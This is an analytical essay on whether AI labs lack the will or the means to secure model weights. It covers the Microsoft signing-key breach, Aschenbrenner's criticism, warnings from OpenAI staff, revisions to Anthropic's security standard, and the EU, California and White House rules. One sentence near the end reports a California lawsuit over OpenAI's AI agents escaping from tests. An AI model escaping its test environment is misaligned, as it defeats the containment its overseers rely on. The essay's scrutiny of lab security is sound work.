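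The hackers had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's servers used to certify logins. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. Its staff replaced such keys by hand but stopped after one replacement caused a large outage. Nobody built an automatic system to replace them, so the old key still worked in 2023. The Board found that other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. It called the intrusion preventable and the company's security culture "inadequate".

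Low priority best explains why Microsoft did not replace the key, and the Board reached the same conclusion. Microsoft had enough money and staff, with revenue of about $212 billion that year and thousands of specialists, and it was one of the world's largest sellers of security products. Lost speed is a slightly better explanation than a lack of money or staff, because replacing keys by hand had disrupted the service, but an automatic system would have removed that problem.

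The case is limited as evidence about AI labs. The hackers worked for a state, so they were more capable than the attackers the baseline is meant to stop. Investigators of a breach will nearly always find a decision that someone should have made differently. The Board also never learned how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had decades of old systems to maintain, while a young lab has few. The comparison with other cloud companies is harder to dismiss, because those companies were also rich, ran similar services and faced the same attackers.

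Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every problem the Board had named. By September it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to security work, about 15% of its 228,000 employees. Microsoft was not short of engineers, since it could move that many people within a year.

### Aschenbrenner's criticism in 2024

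Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that AI labs lack the will to secure themselves. His essay Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, describes the labs as they were more than two years ago. He wrote that they protected their secrets about as well as "random" startups and that most of them refused even basic measures if these had any cost. By his account, thousands of people had access to the most important research ideas, with almost no background checks or internal barriers.

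Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about China, and he thought no private company could stop a determined state without government help. But he considered ordinary economic espionage well within a lab's power to resist. As evidence he cited trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people in the business told him that an hour's conversation could give away enough to wipe out a firm's advantage. They do this without a government programme, so neither money nor staff can be an absolute barrier for a rich lab.

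The comparison is weaker as evidence about organizational will. A trading firm bears nearly the whole loss when a secret gets out, so protecting it is in the firm's own interest. A lab whose model is stolen keeps its own copy, and outsiders suffer much of the harm. Even if the leaders of both companies cared equally about security, the trading firm would still spend more.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner also granted that a security measure that slowed one lab by 10% might be bad for that lab's business. He called this a tragedy of the commons, in which each lab's sensible choice leaves the country worse off. The earlier payoff table shows the same problem, which can arise even when leaders are willing to improve security. However, a lab that runs the baseline controls well loses only an estimated 2% or so of researchers' time, so his 10% figure is more relevant to stricter measures.

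OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said that he had sent board members a memo about weak protection against foreign spies, and that the company formally warned him for it and later cited the memo as a reason for dismissing him. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns had not led to his departure and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

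Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissal. In both accounts, Aschenbrenner raised his concerns inside the company, so at least some of its leaders had heard the criticism before the public did. The dispute adds little on the narrower question of protecting weights from criminals. Aschenbrenner wrote that weight security did not matter much yet, and he considered protecting research ideas more urgent.

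### Later warnings at OpenAI

Other OpenAI employees had raised similar concerns before Aschenbrenner did. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters that staff took security concerns to top leaders and the board before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They said some employees came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026).

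They complained mainly about access to information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, two outside services for sharing code and messages. The repository's size and disorder may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

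OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access rules, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company is among the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions prove that its security programme works. The reply about the weights matters because a lab can leave its code too open and still guard its weights well.

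Open access to code also has advantages. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) notes that comparatively open research helps labs recruit and encourages creative work. Leaders who keep the code open may therefore have weighed the risk and accepted it for the sake of speed. That may be a bad decision, but it would not show indifference to security.

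It is harder to defend the lack of routine checks. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI did not regularly review the security of the internal environments in which it tests models. The company says that its internal tools now get regular reviews. Suppose a lab has 50 such environments and reviews each once a year, at 40 hours apiece:

*50 × 40 hours = 2,000 hours, or about 1.1 people*

At $800,000 a person, that comes to about $0.9 million a year. The reviews need no rare skills and hardly slow anyone down. If a rich lab skipped them for years, it most likely gave them low priority, at least once it had grown. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had fewer than 400 employees and far less revenue, so shortages of money and staff more plausibly explain its response to the earliest warnings.

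The New York Times found similar behaviour more recently. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a shortened version of the newspaper's story, describes emails in which two employees told executives that the company wasn't monitoring and securing its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. This is the most direct evidence that leaders at a rich lab put the schedule first.

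Independent researchers also told the newspaper that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages, and others that could have exposed source code and users' chats. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. Reading a report takes a few hours, so lost speed is a poor reason to disregard one. OpenAI may have had too few people to sort through the reports, since a bounty programme attracts many worthless ones. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

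Will DePue, who left OpenAI's research staff in April 2026, blames competition, writing on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and care more about moving fast than about security, even against America's greatest adversaries. DePue's "can't" implies that leaders have no choice. That is plausible for measures that would slow all research, but it hardly explains why a bug report would go unread.

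### How Anthropic's standard changed

Anthropic has published every version of its security standard, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it later required of itself. Changes to the standard matter because a company that lacks the will to meet it might lower it instead.

| Version | Attackers the lab must stop | How it treats specific controls | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Non-state attackers; states should face "significant expense" | Commits to a list of them | Covered by a programme with multi-party controls |
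| 2.0, October 2024 | Most attackers, but not states that target the company | Requires broad categories, such as access control and monitoring | Excludes only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Same as 2.0 | Same as 2.0 | Excludes everyone who has access to systems that process weights or can request it |

In 2023 Anthropic committed to signed software, laptops that run only allowed programs, multi-party controls, honeypots and a security testing team with access to its code. Staff were to use model weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. Anthropic expected its commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints" and promised to pause developing stronger models if its safety measures fell behind. It also promised a fuller list of controls once RAND had published its study of weight security.

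RAND's study came out in May 2024. That October, Anthropic replaced the specific controls in its policy with broader requirements and moved many of the details to a web page of plans it called "non-binding". Multi-party approval, program allowlisting and honeypots were on that page, so an outsider could no longer say that Anthropic had broken its policy by leaving one out.

Anthropic explained in its change log that it wanted to adapt its safeguards as it learned more about the risks. The new text was also more exact in some ways. It specified which groups of attackers were in scope and included rules for independent checks of the risk assessment, sample audits of the controls and tests by recognized outside experts. The 2023 version's list for this level had no such audit rules beyond a general call for testing, and its promise to make theft "unlikely" was hard to check.

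Anthropic's later conduct supports the more charitable reading of its 2024 policy change. By May 2025 it reported having two-party control, allowlisting, signed code and honeypots, although the policy no longer required them by name. It had also begun to build egress limits, which were missing from the 2023 list. A fixed list might have tied staff to older measures. The change mainly hurt outsiders, who had fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

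The change of May 2025 is more troubling. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May, Anthropic excluded anyone who could reach the systems that process the weights from the threats the standard covers. In the previous version, published only in March, it had promised to reduce "most insider risk" and excluded only insiders recruited by a state for a highly sophisticated operation. Anthropic first applied the standard on 22 May, eight days after the change, when it released Claude Opus 4.

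Anthropic gave two reasons. It was concerned that many people would get a model without safeguards and use it to make weapons, and it thought a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights.

The second reason is weak because a single employee can put a file online, where anyone can download it. Sella Nevo's calculation about 50 fairly reliable people showed that a small group of insiders isn't necessarily a small risk.

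On the other hand, the new text defined a basic and a sophisticated insider for the first time, which made the promise easier to check. Two-party control also works against some of the people the new text excluded. Anthropic applied the whole standard as a precaution, before it had established that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need it, though it could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to delay.

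Anthropic called the 2025 change a "minor revision", which understates it. The change made the standard more precise but also easier to meet, and Anthropic could have added the definitions without widening the exclusion. Most likely, it couldn't yet show strong protection against its own researchers and didn't want to delay a release, though no public document confirms this. If so, the limits were engineering and the wish to release quickly.

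Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, replaced the whole approach with a roadmap of goals and regular risk reports. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause development even where the policy did not require it, whereas a pause had been a central promise of the first version in 2023. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports. The policy now makes fewer commitments in advance but allows more outside review afterwards. Whether that makes it weaker depends on how critical the reviewers are and how much they publish.

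Anthropic's policy has also come to allow for competition. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that a rival's dangerous model would not make its own acceptable. By version 2.2, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It promised to press the US government for regulation in that case. A company that makes this allowance is worried about losing ground to rivals, as the lost-speed explanation predicts.

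### What labs do after an incident

If leaders lack only the will to improve security, it should improve quickly once something frightens them, using money and people they already had. OpenAI's recent conduct fits this well. One of AsiaOne's sources said that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI itself said, according to EconoTimes, that 25% of its product engineers took part in its last security sprint. The two accounts probably describe the same effort.

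The company hasn't said how long the engineers stayed or how many there were. If a lab has 400 product engineers and moves a quarter of them for three months, it gets:

*400 × 25% × 0.25 years = 25 engineer-years*

That is most of the 30 engineer-years that the middle budget allows for one-off work. The lab pays nothing extra in salaries, but its products come out later, and the product engineers would spend some of their time learning security work. Even so, a lab that can do this in August could have done at least part of it in January.

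After its July 2026 security incident, OpenAI also accepted slower model releases in return for stricter safeguards, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Leaders who respond quickly to an incident may not have been indifferent before it. They may have misjudged the risk in good faith, and seeing a defence fail gave them better reason to spend on it. This explanation is less convincing when someone had already told them about the problem, as the two employees in the New York Times' account did.

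Attention to security can also fade after an incident. In a 2002 memo, Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted. The Cyber Safety Review Board quoted the memo 22 years later and concluded that the company had drifted away from it.

### Rules as a substitute for will

If a lab's leaders won't make security a priority, a government might require it. Three sets of rules now touch on weight security at the leading labs. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but labs can sign it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of promises that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

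| Rules | What they ask of a lab | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | State which attackers it means to stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and adopt controls to match | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act |
| California's law | Publish how it secures unreleased weights, and follow what it publishes | Up to $1 million per violation |
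| White House accord | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | None; the promises are voluntary |

The size of the penalties matters if leaders think only about money. For the 2,000-person lab with $13.2 billion in revenue, the largest fine under the AI Act would be:

*3% × $13.2 billion = $396 million*

Resisting criminals costs that lab about $62 million a year on top of ordinary security. The threat of an EU fine alone would justify the spending if going without the baseline created at least a 16% chance each year of the full $396 million penalty. The actual chance seems lower, because the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers only in August 2026 and will probably start with smaller penalties. California's penalties would match the cost only if the lab committed 62 violations a year and received the maximum fine for each.

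California's law also gives labs a reason to promise less. It sets no minimum level of security but penalizes a company for failing to follow its own published framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise a lab to describe its controls in general terms. The EU code partly avoids this problem by listing objectives and controls, such as background checks on people with access to the weights, though a signatory can use other measures that achieve the same goal.

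The accord has the nearest deadlines. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report of December 2026, says that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to have their teams and auditors in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what those auditors must check. A safety team may also spend most of its time on model behavior and little on theft.

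The American defence contractors who neglected their basic requirements showed that rules work only if somebody inspects. But inspection has limits too, since the 2016 key still worked even though Microsoft's cloud services had passed the US government's security authorization. An auditor can easily confirm that a lab has a two-party approval system, but it takes much longer to find out whether the approvers read the requests.

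Courts can order a company to adopt a particular safeguard as well as fine it. EconoTimes reports that California's attorney general asked for such an order in November 2026, in a lawsuit over OpenAI's AI agents escaping from tests. A lab whose weights were stolen through its own carelessness might face a similar lawsuit, though the OpenAI case isn't about stolen weights.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require AI developers, and the firms that run their models, to secure the systems they control. A company that fears losing speed has reason to want such a rule, since it would slow rivals equally. But the lack of a rule is a less convincing reason to wait, because the baseline costs so little that OpenAI could meet it alone. It may already do so, though outsiders don't know.

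### Where the will explanation is weakest

Leaders who want better security still have to hire people to build it. A fast-growing lab that wants 5% of its staff in security may have only 3.5% because of hiring delays, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a lab that wanted only 3.5%. Some labs offer very high pay for specialists and, by one account, still can't fill the posts.

Anthropic's numbers fit this pattern. In May 2024 it said that around 8% of its employees worked in security-adjacent areas. A year later the share was 5.2%. If the company had doubled from 500 to 1,000 people in between, its security staff would still have grown from 40 to 52. The comparison is rough because Anthropic may have counted different jobs in the two years.

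Leaders do choose how fast the rest of the company grows. In the earlier hiring example, the lab that ended the year with 141 security staff could have kept security at 5% of its workforce by stopping at 2,820 employees instead of 4,000. That would have meant giving up 1,180 other hires, more than half of those it made that year. Few boards would agree to this, and it would be misleading to call their refusal a lack of will.

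Engineering takes time as well. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic called its safeguards achievable with enough investment "and advance planning". It had published the first version of the standard in September 2023, and it said 20 months later that it had met the standard, with some of the work unfinished. Anthropic may not have been hurrying throughout, because the standard applied only once a model was capable enough. But mapping how data moves through hundreds of changing research systems is slow at any budget, and so is dividing up a code repository that thousands of people use every day.

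Outsiders also judge labs' security from an unrepresentative sample. The people who talk to reporters are mostly those who lost an argument or left. Five sources are well under 1% of the staff at a company of several thousand. Thefts that controls prevent rarely make the news, and a lab that described its defences in detail would help attackers. OpenAI's critics saw the open code repository, but they may not have known how well the company guarded its weights.

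Outsiders also miss the gaps that nobody leaks, so this uncertainty doesn't favour the labs in particular. Labs could reduce it without revealing where the gaps are by publishing how many of their overdue security fixes overall are waiting for a new hire, how many for engineering work and how many for an executive's decision.
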